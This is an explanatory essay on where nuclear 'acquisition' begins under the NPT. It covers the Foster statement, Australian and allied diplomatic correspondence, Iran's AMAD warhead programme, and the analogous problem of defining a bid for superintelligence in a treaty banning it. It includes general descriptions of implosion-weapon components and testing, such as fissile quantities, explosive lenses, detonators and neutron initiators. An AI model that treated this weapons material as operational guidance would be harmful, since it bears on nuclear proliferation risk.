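# What counts as acquisition: ambiguous weapons work under the NPT, Iran's AMAD plan, and defining a bid for superintelligence

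## Why is it hard to say when acquisition begins?

Under the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), most of the world's states promise not to obtain nuclear weapons, but the treaty does not define when obtaining one begins. A government can therefore do much of the work on a bomb, as Iran did under the AMAD plan it halted in 2003, and lawyers can still argue for years over whether it broke that promise. Some researchers want states to forbid building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. Such a ban would raise a similar question, because it would need to define what counts as trying to build one.

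### What the treaty forbids

Under the NPT, a nuclear-weapon state is one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which covers the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other member is a non-nuclear-weapon state. Article II of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs, requires each of these states "not to manufacture or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices", not to accept them from anyone else, and not to "seek or receive any assistance" in making them.

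A state breaks the NPT's assistance clause just by seeking help, but the manufacture clause doesn't mention trying, preparing or researching. Levite and Dalton (2026) point out in *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold* that the treaty also doesn't define "manufacture or otherwise acquire".

Four other articles are relevant to the argument. Article I forbids the nuclear-weapon states to hand over weapons or to help, encourage or induce anyone else to make them. Article III requires non-nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards, the accounting and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Article IV preserves every member's "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, as long as it complies with Articles I and II. Article X lets a member leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have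 jeopardised its supreme interests.

The lack of an agreed definition of "manufacture" matters because Article IV of the NPT protects the right to peaceful nuclear work up to the point where manufacture begins.

### The steps to a bomb

The Office of Technology Assessment's *Technical Aspects of Nuclear Proliferation* (1993), a study for the US Congress, divides acquiring a usable nuclear weapon into three stages: making the nuclear material, building a weapon around it, and fitting the weapon to something that can carry it. Everything after making the material is called weaponization. The steps below are for the implosion design, in which explosives crush a core of nuclear material. A cruder "gun" design fires two pieces of uranium together and needs less of this work.

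The first step is to get fissile material, whose atoms can sustain a chain reaction. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the useful isotope. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to 2 to 5 percent, and bomb designers prefer more than 80 percent. Centrifuges raise the concentration by spinning uranium gas, and the same kind of machine can make reactor fuel or bomb material, as the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026) explains. The alternative is plutonium, which forms inside reactors. A state must then separate it chemically from the spent fuel, which is called reprocessing. For planning purposes, the IAEA counts 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium or 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for one bomb.

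Next comes the metal core. Technicians convert the enriched uranium to metal, then cast and machine it into shape.

The core explodes only if it is squeezed evenly from every side. Detonators and explosive lenses do the squeezing. A detonator sets off a wave that spreads outwards from a point. Lenses, or a system that ignites the charge at many points over its surface, reshape these waves into one that closes in on the centre. Small timing errors spoil the symmetry, so weapon designers want detonators that fire almost exactly together.

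At the centre sits the neutron source, often a small capsule, which releases a burst of neutrons under compression and starts the chain reaction.

Designers then have to find out whether the device would work. They model it on computers and run hydrodynamic experiments, in which they detonate the explosives around a stand-in metal such as tungsten and use very fast X-ray equipment to see whether the metal was compressed symmetrically. The Office of Technology Assessment judged that a competent designer could have high confidence in a relatively unsophisticated fission weapon without a full nuclear test, so there may be no nuclear explosion to detect.

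Even when states tested or prepared to test, outsiders could learn little from this about when acquisition happened. South Africa was preparing a test site in 1977, before it had produced any highly enriched uranium. Under pressure, it did not test, but it still built a handful of weapons. India exploded a device in 1974 but, according to Levite and Dalton, probably did not start producing a stockpile of weapon components until the 1980s or early 1990s.

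The last step is fitting the weapon to a missile, whose nose section must hold the warhead and protect it through launch and re-entry. A state with combat aircraft can skip this step.

| Step | Nuclear material? | Lawful uses of the same work |
|---|---|---|
| Fissile material | Yes | Fuel for power and research reactors |
| Metal core | Yes, though a team can rehearse with substitutes | Some for uranium metal, hardly any for machined bomb cores |
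| Explosive lenses and detonators | No | Mining, oil wells, demolition, armour-piercing weapons |
| Neutron source | Sometimes | Calibrating instruments |
| Simulation and non-nuclear tests | Usually not | Reactor physics, conventional munitions, materials research |
| Fitting to a missile | No | Conventional warheads |

The innocent explanations in the right-hand column become less plausible as the work gets more specialised. Explosives are used everywhere, and Bergner and Laderman (2026), in *High-Explosives Testing in Nuclear Weapons Programmes*, found no consistently distinctive physical features, at least in open sources, that separate a nuclear-related explosives site from a conventional one. When a nuclear-related site can be identified, it is usually by its surroundings, such as a known nuclear facility next door. In its report on Iran, the IAEA (2011) accepted that very fast detonators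 and the equipment to fire many at once had non-nuclear uses, "albeit few". It called hydrodynamic experiments with nuclear material or substitutes "strong indicators of possible weapon development". Iran's alleged studies also included computer models of a uranium core under shock compression and the resulting explosive yield, and the IAEA could not see what else they might be for.

The work that most clearly points to a weapon tends to come late, and much of it involves no nuclear material. Enrichment is easier to monitor, but it is compatible with a power programme until quite far along.

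### What safeguards cover

This matters because safeguards focus mostly on nuclear material. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the kind the NPT requires, a government declares its whole inventory of certain nuclear materials and the related facilities. The IAEA then checks that none of the declared material is missing and looks for signs of undeclared material or activities. This focus is reasonable because producing the material is the hardest part of making a bomb and, short of a test, the most visible.

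Under the NPT, a state can stockpile weapon-usable material under inspection, withdraw from the treaty, and assert that the inspectors have no further claim on the material. Levite and Dalton define a threshold state as one that has deliberately gathered the means to build at least one device within roughly three to six months of deciding to. Article X requires three months' notice of withdrawal, so such a state could be lawfully out of the treaty at about the time its first bomb was ready.

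The other gap is weaponization, and experts disagree about how big it is. In 2005 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, remarked that the agency had limited legal authority to investigate weaponization "absent some nexus linking the activity to nuclear material". Some states have since read this as a rule that inspectors have no right to ask about weaponization when no nuclear material is involved. The disputed cases include explosive lenses and materials that can be used in neutron sources, such as polonium and tritium.

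*IAEA Safeguards* (2019), from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP), rejects that reading. The standard agreement lets the IAEA request a special inspection whenever its information is not adequate for its responsibilities, whether or not nuclear material is present. Also, if a state seems to be designing a warhead, its declarations about nuclear material become doubtful, and checking those declarations is clearly the IAEA's job. Levite and Dalton describe the agency's remit more narrowly, as exclusively about fissile material and associated activities, and add that no other international body has a formal mandate to assess weaponization or delivery vehicles.

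VCDNP seems to have the better case on the legal text, but practice looks more like what Levite and Dalton describe. By VCDNP's own count, the IAEA had formally invoked a special inspection at undeclared sites only once, in North Korea in 1993, and North Korea refused. Many states have accepted an Additional Protocol that gives inspectors wider access, but its main tool at undeclared sites is environmental sampling, which is also a way to find traces of nuclear material. Inspectors may follow a lead about weaponization, but nobody has the routine job of looking for one.

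### The same problem with superintelligence

An AI model is a program whose abilities come from adjusting a very large set of numbers using data, and a training run is the computation that adjusts them. Post-training is further work on a model after the main training run to make it better at particular tasks. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of an international expert assessment, improvements in AI increasingly come from post-training, which makes it hard to say when a capable model comes into being.

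A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, and the size of a training run is measured in total FLOP. The largest runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. A single chip doing 10^15 operations per second would need about 3,200 years to do that many, so developers spread a run over many thousands of AI chips, which are processors built to do many simple calculations at once. The chip usually used for comparison is NVIDIA's H100. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, estimates in its *Summary* of a draft treaty for such a ban that sixteen H100s cost about half a million dollars in 2025 and amount to the computing cluster of a well-funded university lab.

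A bid for superintelligence is a project by a state or company to build it. This definition leaves open which projects qualify, just as the word "manufacture" does in the NPT.

It is hard to say when acquisition begins because a ban has to take effect before the forbidden thing exists. Once a state has a working bomb, other governments can no longer prevent it from getting one and are dealing with a nuclear power. MIRI thinks the situation would be far worse with superintelligence, and that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds it with present methods. Many AI researchers think that is too pessimistic. Still, a ban makes little sense unless it would be too late to act after discovering a finished superintelligence.

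The early steps towards acquisition look like ordinary lawful work. Levite and Dalton compare a state moving towards the bomb to a mountaineer. On the lower slopes, people out for a walk share the path with people who mean to reach the summit, and an observer cannot tell them apart. The same is true of AI. A company that wants a model to write software or read medical scans buys the same chips, and runs much the same kind of training, as one pursuing superintelligence, and the same company may well be doing both.

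A rule can define the start of acquisition by the purpose of the work, by a list of forbidden activities, or by the capability reached. The Foster criteria, a 1968 American statement about the NPT, rely heavily on purpose. A list of activities applies to anyone who carries them out, whatever their reasons. A capability test depends on how close a project is to the forbidden result. For example, a threshold state is one that is three to six months from a weapon.

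Unlike a superintelligence, a bomb has a known design. The Office of Technology Assessment wrote in 1993 that the basic principles had been public for decades, and that successful programmes had shown that determined researchers could work out the engineering themselves. Critical Threats Project's *Dispersed but Not Degraded* (2015) lists the parts in one sentence: the core, a firing set, detonators, explosive lenses, a heavy shell to reflect neutrons back, and a neutron source. An inspector who finds several of these together has a fair idea of what they are for.

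A drafter can list forbidden bomb work because the design of a bomb is known. Nobody knows how much computation superintelligence would take or which algorithms would produce it, so any list of forbidden work has to be a guess from current methods that somebody keeps revising. MIRI's draft allows for some of this. It limits the size of training runs and gives a technical body the power to revise the limits, since better algorithms and hardware keep lowering the computation that a dangerous system would need.

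## What did the NPT's drafters mean by "manufacture"?

The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the NPT between 1965 and 1968, mostly at the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee in Geneva, which they chaired together. In earlier drafts, both proposed some ban on preparing to make a bomb as well as on making one. The final text bans only manufacture and doesn't define where it starts. The closest thing to an official definition is a short statement that William Foster, head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, gave to the Senate in July 1968. American officials had used almost the same words two months earlier in a note to Australia, an ally that wanted to know how close to a bomb it could legally get.

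### How preparation dropped out of the text

The Soviet draft of 24 September 1965 went further than the treaty. Under it, states without nuclear weapons would have promised not to "prepare for the manufacture" of them, alone or with others, at home or abroad. The ban on preparations abroad was probably aimed at West Germany, which had promised on joining NATO not to make atomic weapons on its own territory.

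In February 1966 Alva Myrdal, Sweden's delegate to the committee, took up the Soviet phrase. She agreed that it was important to block the road to a bomb early, but she described manufacture as a long ladder with many rungs and asked at which rung a barrier would be reasonable and feasible. A ban on the final act alone would come only after a long chain of decisions, while one that reached back to politicians' first thoughts and scientists' laboratory work would be hard to apply, and governments would see it as meddling. She wondered whether the committee could find "a middle link" on which to focus the prohibition.

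At least one later history dates this speech to 24 February 1968, which can't be right. Myrdal spoke at the committee's 243rd meeting, and the Eighteen Nation Disarmament Commission's *Final verbatim record of the 375th meeting* (1968) is dated 7 March 1968, so the committee would have had to meet 132 times in twelve days. The year matters because Myrdal, speaking in early 1966, was commenting on a proposed ban on preparation that was still under negotiation.

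The amended US draft of March 1966 was narrower than the Soviet draft. It mentioned preparation only in the clause on assistance, so a state could prepare to manufacture a bomb as long as it did so without outside help. The final treaty left preparation out of both the clause on manufacture and the clause on assistance.

The negotiators removed a proposed ban on preparation, which is some evidence that preparation is lawful. The American explanation supports this inference up to a point. In a note to Australia, which Shaw (1968) sent home in full in *Cablegram from Shaw to Department of External Affairs*, the United States said it had decided early on that a ban on all research and development that might contribute to a bomb would be "impractical", because it would restrict peaceful nuclear energy too much and create "enormous verification problems".

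But this shows only that some useful work falls short of manufacture, not which work. A negotiator could drop the word "prepare" to protect reactor research and still think that machining a bomb core is manufacture. The treaty also forbids states from seeking help "in the manufacture" of a weapon but no longer mentions help with preparation. If the deletion permitted everything short of final assembly, a state could have foreign experts design its bomb and develop every part of it. The Americans had tried to ban this kind of help in 1966, and it is hard to believe that they later decided to allow it.

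Countries with civil nuclear industries had the opposite worry, that "manufacture" might cover too much. In November 1967 Switzerland gave the two co-chairs an aide-memoire, an informal diplomatic note, setting out its reading of Article II. The Swiss wrote that mining uranium, enriching it, extracting plutonium from used fuel, and producing fuel elements or heavy water were not manufacture when done "for civil purposes". They added that the treaty's co-authors could confirm this.

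The Swiss list contains the most sensitive steps in producing bomb material, and the condition attached to it depends entirely on purpose. Every item concerns nuclear material or running reactors, so the list didn't help anyone decide how to treat explosives, neutron sources or warhead design.

### What the Americans told their allies

Australia pressed harder than any other country to find out what "manufacture" meant. *Australia and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1945–1974* (Reynolds and Lee, 2013), an official collection of government papers, includes much of the correspondence. Part of the government wanted to keep the option of building a bomb. A report to the cabinet in April 1968 said that Australia had an interest in developing "its potential to manufacture nuclear weapons" as far as it could without breaching the treaty.

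The American answers changed as the Australians asked more. In March 1968 an official of Foster's agency told the Australian embassy that the treaty didn't deal with research and development, and that the United States read the prohibitions narrowly and literally. In April, American officials visiting Canberra said that "manufacture" excluded any work with a conceivable peaceful intent, even if it also brought a state closer to a bomb. They agreed at first that a state could take work with no peaceful aim "to a point just short of final manufacture", but drew back in further discussion. They now said that some preparatory work on actually creating an explosive device was an integral part of manufacture and therefore forbidden. They would not specify which work, and expected individual cases to settle the matter over the years, particularly at the IAEA.

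The Australians called what was left a "grey area". A defence paper in March had estimated that, without the treaty, Australia would need seven to ten years to build an independent nuclear capability. In April, officials used the American view to calculate that Australia could cut this lead time to about three years without breaching the treaty. On this reading, a party could lawfully complete work that took up more than half the time needed to build a bomb.

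On 2 May Patrick Shaw, the Australian ambassador to the United Nations, raised the point with Adrian Fisher, the American ambassador who had presented the treaty's safeguards article to the Geneva committee in January. In *Cablegram from Shaw to Department of External Affairs*, Shaw (1968) reported telling Fisher bluntly that Australia understood the treaty as meant to stop the production of weapons, not to stop states improving their capacity to produce them if they later wished to leave the treaty. Fisher promised to look into what the United States could say. In their reply, which the Department of External Affairs (1968) discussed in a cable to Shaw, the Americans referred to an "apparent misunderstanding" about the prohibitions and warned that a debate about "manufacture" in the UN General Assembly would be unhelpful, and perhaps damaging from Australia's own standpoint.

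Britain was franker about why it wanted no debate. In a second message of 2 May, again titled *Cablegram from Shaw to Department of External Affairs* (1968), Shaw reported a talk with the British disarmament ambassador, I. F. Porter. Porter didn't want the General Assembly discussing how far a state could go towards a nuclear capability without breaking the treaty. He feared that too much discussion might produce a tighter definition than the British one. The vagueness of "manufacture" was therefore partly deliberate, since at least one of the treaty's main supporters preferred to leave the term vague.

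Other allies gave Australia inconsistent answers. A West German ambassador said his government's view would allow any nuclear work short of assembling a device (Australian Mission to the United Nations, *Cablegram from Mission to the United Nations to Department of External Affairs*, 1968). Canada's government lawyers were more cautious. They thought the ban's reach depended on how broadly one read "manufacture", Bailey reported from Ottawa in *Cablegram from Bailey to Department of External Affairs* (1968). They considered this a question for technicians, and suspected that their own technicians would disagree about it.

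Most governments at the United Nations cared more about the treaty's unequal terms than about the meaning of "manufacture". India and Brazil objected that it let the five nuclear powers go on manufacturing nuclear weapons while forbidding everyone else to start. An Australian delegate told colleagues in June that other delegations had shown relatively little interest in the points Australia raised, and that most of those who were interested preferred to handle them in private consultations or at the IAEA. He thought Australia's views on "manufacture" were widely shared, but the discussion that produced the best-known interpretation of Article II took place largely between the United States and its friends.

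### Foster's statement, part by part

Foster testified to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on 10 July 1968, nine days after the treaty opened for signature. He answered a question about what Article II prohibited with a statement that the Congressional Research Service reprints in full. The statement repeats the May note to Australia almost word for word, but leaves out the paragraph on why a ban on research would have been impractical.

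Foster began by saying that the general intent seemed clear but that it was not possible "at this time" to write a comprehensive definition of "manufacture". He doubted that any general formula could deal with every imaginable situation, and he went on to offer observations and examples. Later writers call these "criteria", which makes them sound more like a finished test than they are.

The central observation is that facts indicating an activity's purpose was to acquire a nuclear explosive device "would tend to show non-compliance". This can apply to any activity, even one as ordinary as testing explosives. Someone has to infer the purpose from facts, and "tend to show" implies that a bomb-related purpose is evidence of non-compliance but not conclusive.

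The purpose also has to be acquiring a device. A government that only wants to be able to build one later could say, perhaps truthfully, that it has not decided to acquire anything. This was roughly the position of the officials in Canberra who wanted a three-year lead time, and it is that of a threshold state. Foster's wording doesn't clearly cover such governments. Including them would stretch "acquisition" a good deal, though one could argue that the only sensible reason to gather the means to build a bomb quickly is to have one eventually.

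Foster then gave two examples in firmer language. Building an experimental or prototype explosive device "would be covered by the term 'manufacture'", and so would producing components "which could only have relevance" to such a device. A state can therefore breach Article II well before it has a usable weapon. Both examples follow from the sentence about purpose. Nobody makes a prototype bomb, or a part with no other use, for an innocent reason, so an investigator who finds either one hardly needs to prove intent separately.

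The word "only" limits Foster's description, because many of the important parts of an implosion bomb have some other use, however rare. The IAEA accepted that even very fast detonators have a few other uses. A machined uranium core would probably meet the description, but a detonator or a high-speed camera would not, so whether making one counts as manufacture again depends on its purpose.

The April talks and the written statement also differ on purpose. In Canberra the American team protected any work with a *conceivable* peaceful intent, while the statement refers to facts about the work's *actual* purpose. Suppose a military laboratory develops multipoint detonators for a warhead, and a mining company could in principle use the same detonators. The April formula would probably protect the laboratory, but under Foster's, a memo that mentions the warhead would tend to show a breach. Australia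 kept using the looser version. On 17 May, four days after receiving the note, Shaw put a high burden of proof on the accuser by telling the General Assembly that the treaty prohibited no nuclear activity until it was "clearly established" that someone would use it to manufacture a weapon or other explosive device.

Foster said that placing an activity under safeguards inspections would not in itself settle whether it complied with the treaty, though it would help reduce suspicion. This is sensible, since inspected material can still be used in a bomb.

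The United States ended with activities that it would not consider violations "per se". Uranium enrichment and the stockpiling of fissile material were acceptable if they were connected with a peaceful programme and under safeguards. So were plutonium-fuelled reactors, research on the properties of plutonium metal, and fast breeder reactors, which can produce more plutonium than they use. The list resembles the Swiss one, but adds a requirement for inspection. "Per se" matters here too, because it means that the activity alone is not a violation, but other facts could still show a forbidden purpose.

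James Acton, a physicist who works on nuclear policy, concluded in Arms Control Wonk's *What Does Article IV Mean?* (2008) that Foster allowed almost anything short of building a bomb, provided that it was safeguarded and peaceful in intent. That slightly overstates what Foster allowed, since he also ruled out parts useful only in a bomb. Acton added that intent is impossible to determine in practice. This is a serious objection to Foster's whole approach, but it is probably too strong as a general rule, because purpose is much easier to infer from a prototype bomb than from a centrifuge.

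### Design work, simulation and dual-use tests

Both of Foster's firm examples, prototypes and components, are physical objects, so they don't include a bomb design on paper or a computer model of an imploding core. His sentence about purpose might cover such work if it is part of an effort to get a weapon, but might not if the government can say it was trying to understand a neighbour's programme or find out how long a bomb would take.

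Australian officials faced this problem before Foster testified. In a March 1968 note printed by Reynolds and Lee, the Defence Department assumed that Australia could still do theoretical studies based on available information. The department was less sure about studies of implosion, which it thought could hardly have any aim except a weapon and so might breach Article II. In another paper, the Atomic Energy Commission and the Department of Supply said flatly that joining the treaty would prohibit work on knowledge relevant to weapon design. Foster's text does not resolve this disagreement.

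Dual-use experiments are harder still. A West German official told the Australians in May 1968 that Japan was worried the treaty might restrict its research on controlled fusion, because one projected process might involve pulses of pressure comparable to those in a multi-kiloton nuclear explosion. Physicists could have learned something relevant to weapons from such work while honestly trying to build a power station. Foster's examples don't settle whether the treaty allowed it, since the equipment has a civil use and the work is not on his list of permitted activities. An outsider would have to ask who was paying for the experiment, who was running it and what they meant to do with the results. The same difficulty came up decades later with Iran's explosives tests.

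Foster's statement is reasonably clear about the top of Myrdal's ladder, meaning a prototype or a part with no use outside a weapon, and about safeguarded civil work near the bottom. Most weaponization research falls between the two. If the statement covers any step in between, it is making a single-purpose component, and a state can do a great deal of design and testing before then.

### How much weight one state's reading carries

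The usual rules for interpreting treaties are in Articles 31 and 32 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. The convention came after the NPT and does not apply to it retroactively, but international courts treat these two articles as customary law, which also binds states. Article 31 starts from the ordinary meaning of the words, in their context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. Context includes a document that one party made in connection with the treaty's conclusion, but only if the other parties accepted it as related to the treaty. Interpreters must also consider later practice that shows the parties agree on what the treaty means. Article 32 lets them use the negotiating record and the circumstances of the treaty's conclusion to confirm a meaning, or to find one when the text is still ambiguous.

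The ordinary meaning of "manufacture" helps a little. Producing the parts of a thing is normally a stage in manufacturing it, which supports Foster on components, but doing calculations about it is normally not manufacture. The treaty's object, stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, supports a broader reading, while Article IV's protection of peaceful nuclear energy supports a narrower one.

The stricter category in Article 31 would require acceptance by the other parties, and there is little evidence of it. The Americans circulated their note more widely than they had intended, after the Belgians heard about it. Britain received a copy, and the United States arranged to send the text to Canada, Japan and the members of Euratom, the European atomic energy community, with the other NATO delegations to follow. These countries made up much of the industrial West but only a small part of the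 treaty's eventual membership. The Soviet Union, which had written the treaty with the Americans, gave public assurances that the treaty would not restrict peaceful research. Porter believed that the Soviets also shared the British view of how much research and development the treaty allowed, but a British diplomat's impression doesn't amount to Soviet acceptance of the American text.

One recipient, Italy, did object. On 11 July 1968, the day after Foster's testimony, its ambassador in Canberra asked Australia to help keep parts of the note away from Congress. *Record by Booker of Meeting with Majoli* (Booker, 1968) preserves a memorandum in which Italy argued that the ban on components had no basis in any article of the treaty and would limit research further. Australia instead hoped that Congress would endorse the text, because that would make the American assurances harder to withdraw.

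The Italian memorandum challenged Foster's criteria, though less strongly than it seems to, whereas the disarmament scholar Josef Goldblat held, according to Arms Control Wonk, that nobody had challenged them. Italy described the ban as covering parts that *might* be used in an explosive device, while the American text covered only parts with no other use. Booker, the Australian official at the meeting, said Australia read the treaty as banning no manufacturing process that had a peaceful purpose. The ambassador replied that if this reading was correct, he believed his government would fully accept it. The reading the two men agreed on was looser than what Foster had told the Senate.

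Foster's statement therefore fits best under Article 32, as evidence of what the negotiators thought they were agreeing to. The Senate testimony is weak evidence by itself, since it came after the text was final and was addressed to a domestic audience. The May note is stronger evidence because the United States gave it to another government while the General Assembly was still debating the draft. Even so, a confidential assurance to one ally is little evidence of what other countries had in mind. The Canadian lawyers thought that declarations by the negotiating parties could affect a treaty's meaning, but they were writing about the term "nuclear weapons", and they also thought that each party would judge for itself whether another had violated the treaty.

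Foster's words have probably had more influence than their legal status suggests, because nobody produced a similarly detailed alternative and the United States kept using them. The State Department cited them in 2005 when it accused Iran of violating Article II. That accusation relied on the interpretation that a state's apparent intentions can make otherwise lawful nuclear work a violation. The Congressional Research Service notes that not all experts share this interpretation.

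## What was Iran's AMAD plan, and how far did it get?

The AMAD plan was a secret programme, run from Iran's defence ministry, to develop a nuclear warhead for a missile. Most of the work took place in 2002 and 2003, and senior officials stopped it abruptly in late 2003. By then engineers had test-fired explosive systems and small neutron sources and had studied how to fit a warhead to a missile, but Iran had not made the highly enriched uranium needed for the warhead's core. This account comes from IAEA reports, and the agency has changed some important findings since it first saw the evidence in 2005. Iran says that no such plan existed.

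### From research centre to warhead programme

In 1989 Iran set up the Physics Research Centre at Lavisan-Shian in Tehran. Iran has said the centre's job was to prepare for nuclear attacks and accidents and to advise the defence ministry. The annex to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council* (2011) gives a different account, based largely on information from other governments. In that account the centre managed an undeclared nuclear programme, and its work moved into the AMAD plan in the late 1990s or early 2000s. Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the plan's executive officer, ran it through the Orchid Office.

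Ostensibly private companies provided cover for purchases. One of them, Kimia Maadan, also helped buy equipment for Iran's civil atomic energy organisation, so a supplier could not have told from the customer's name which programme an order was for.

Project 5 was meant to supply uranium for a secret enrichment programme, and the enriched uranium would be turned into metal. Project 111 dealt with fitting a new payload into the nose of the Shahab 3 missile. In May 2008 the IAEA still could not show Iran any connection between the two projects. Without one, they could be taken for a small chemistry project and a missile study. Inspectors later saw documents that linked the projects, and therefore linked nuclear material to the new warhead.

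Piotrowski's *Military Nuclear Programme of Iran* (2025) puts the plan's goal at five warheads. That number appears in neither the 2011 report nor the IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran’s Nuclear Programme* (2015). It probably comes from files that Israel took from a Tehran warehouse in 2018.

### The documents, and Iran's case against them

There are two main collections of papers. According to Piotrowski, German and American intelligence obtained the earlier one in 2004, on a laptop. It runs to more than a thousand pages of letters, reports, slides, videos and engineering drawings. The IAEA calls it the "alleged studies" documentation, and most of the detail about AMAD in the 2011 report comes from it. The 2018 archive is far larger. Iran International, a news outlet, reported that Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, put it at 55,000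 pages and another 55,000 digital files. Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025) write in *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* that the IAEA now has the whole archive.

Iran responded to the earlier collection in May 2008 with a 117-page assessment. Iran confirmed some of the names of people, places and organisations, but it called the documents forged and focused on flaws in their form and format. It also argued that electronic files are easy to fabricate or alter, and dismissed the papers on the warhead's firing system as "an animation game".

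The IAEA replied in 2011 that the papers were unlikely to be forged because there were so many of them and they were complex and consistent. They included the routine correspondence that a working programme produces. More than ten governments had supplied other information, such as financial records and procurement and travel details, which tended to support the papers. The agency had also interviewed people involved, including a member of the smuggling network that sold Iran centrifuge technology.

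Iran's point about electronic files is fair, since a digital copy has no ink or paper to test. Outsiders also have a hard time judging how independent the ten governments were, because the IAEA did not name them and intelligence services share material. The best support for the papers is what Iran confirmed or inspectors saw for themselves. In 2015 inspectors visited two workshops where, according to the papers, engineers had made missile parts. They found that the workshops were the ones described and had the right capabilities.

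Iran also argued that answering some of the questions would expose secrets about its conventional weapons and missiles, which is a real concern for any government in that position. According to the Congressional Research Service, the IAEA offered Iran several ways to show that the work was not nuclear while protecting those secrets, but Iran did not provide the information.

### The strands of work

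| Strand | What Iran did, according to the IAEA | Main evidence | Nuclear material? | Iran's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium metal and core | Practised converting uranium compounds to metal; prepared to make core parts | AMAD papers, other governments | None in this work; lead oxide stood in for uranium | No metalwork specifically for nuclear devices |
| Detonators | Developed fast, safe detonators and equipment to fire several together | AMAD papers, Iranian conference papers, Iran's own account | No | Safer handling of explosives; oil and gas wells |
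| Multipoint initiation | Set off at least one large hemispherical charge in 2003 | Other governments, a foreign expert's publications | None reported | Better conventional munitions; no work on hemispheres |
| Hydrodynamic tests | Made stand-in bomb parts from dense metal; installed an explosives chamber at Parchin | Other governments, satellite images | Not established | The Parchin building stored chemicals for explosives |
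| Neutron initiator | Made and tested small neutron sources | Other governments; firmer findings in 2025 | Yes, natural uranium metal in 2003 | Only general neutron research |
| Computer modelling | Modelled a nuclear device before 2004 and in 2005–2009 | Other governments, similar passages in Iranian publications | Not needed | A doctoral thesis; conventional munitions |
| Missile re-entry vehicle | Studied how to fit a spherical payload into the Shahab 3 | AMAD papers, two workshops | None reported | Fabricated documents |
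| Test-site preparation | Tried firing equipment over long distances; held a paper on test logistics | AMAD papers, other governments | None reported | No specific answer in the IAEA's reports |

Iran never denied developing the detonators. It told inspectors that its defence ministry had decided in December 2000 to make explosives work safer, and in 2014 it listed five accidents as the reason. The IAEA found that these accidents did not fit the programme's timeframe and were unrelated to it. In October 2015 Iran listed six more, which did fit the timeframe, though at least one did not seem to involve a detonator. Iran also pointed to oil and gas drilling, but by its own account that industry identified a need for the detonators only around 2007. The detonators do have civil uses, which the IAEA acknowledged were growing, but these don't explain Iran's work between 2000 and 2003.

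The dispute over multipoint initiation is about shape. Iran showed inspectors a ring-shaped device for improving conventional munitions and said it had also tried the technology in cylinders, for a military purpose it would not specify. It denied any work on hemispheres, the shape that matters for an implosion bomb. The 2011 report describes a large hemispherical test in 2003 whose dimensions matched the payload that Project 111's engineers were trying to fit into the missile. It also describes help from a foreign expert who had spent much of his career in his own country's nuclear weapons programme. Iran confirmed that he was in the country from 1996 to 2001 but said he was there to help make nanodiamonds, tiny diamonds produced with explosives. The IAEA met him and read his publications, one of which helped it confirm the design of the chamber at Parchin.

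Inspectors visited Parchin, a large military complex, twice in 2005 and found nothing relevant, because none of the areas they had chosen from satellite images contained the building now thought to have housed the chamber. When the IAEA asked to see that building in February 2012, satellites began to record heavy work on the site. Iran covered the building, replaced parts of its walls and roof, demolished five other structures and scraped the ground. Inspectors finally entered in September 2015 and found no chamber. Samples contained two particles of processed natural uranium, which the IAEA considered too few to prove anything, but no trace of the explosives chemicals that Iran said it had stored there. The samples therefore do not support Iran's explanation, but they also do not show which experiments, if any, took place inside.

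The papers on the missile describe at least 14 successive designs for the payload chamber and a firing system that could set off the payload in the air or on impact. IAEA experts and specialists from governments that had not supplied the papers compared possible payloads, including chemical, biological and conventional ones, and concluded that only a nuclear warhead fitted. In May 2008 Iranian officials agreed that the papers, if true, would describe a nuclear weapons programme. The dispute over the missile work is therefore almost entirely about whether the papers are genuine.

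The work on nuclear material looks weaker. The smuggling network had given Iran a 15-page document on making uranium metal and shaping it into hemispheres, which Iran said it had not asked for. In 2015 the IAEA found no activities it could trace directly to that document or to any bomb design from the network. It also judged Project 5's process for making uranium compounds technically flawed and worse than the one Iran already had in its declared programme. A secret team working apart from the civil programme might well have produced an inferior process, though a sceptic could take the flaws as a sign of forgery, since a state with a good process has little reason to develop a bad one.

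### What stopped in 2003, and what went on

An Iranian exile group exposed the enrichment site at Natanz in August 2002, and by the following year inspectors were asking for access to more sites. According to information other governments gave the IAEA, senior Iranian officials issued the halt order in late 2003 because they worried about the security situation in Iraq and neighbouring countries. Piotrowski attributes the decision to the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, and adds that it included hiding traces of the plan before inspections.

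Staff stayed on to write up what they had achieved. The teams then cleaned or got rid of equipment and workplaces so that little would reveal the work. Iran had completely cleared the Lavisan-Shian site by early 2004, and said it did so to return the land to the city. The write-ups suggest that someone wanted to be able to resume the work, although engineers also document projects they never expect to reopen.

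Fakhrizadeh continued to lead the organisations that succeeded AMAD. The first had at least seven research centres, which worked openly on conventional military technology with some possible nuclear applications. In a 2011 report, the IAEA listed several activities after 2003 that concerned it. Iran had reportedly experimented with a smaller version of the hemispherical explosive system, though for non-nuclear purposes. In 2005 an official had asked a university for help with calculations about a uranium sphere compressed by explosives. A four-year effort to validate the neutron source began in about 2006, and the computer models of a uranium core dated from 2008 and 2009. The IAEA concluded that some work might still be going on.

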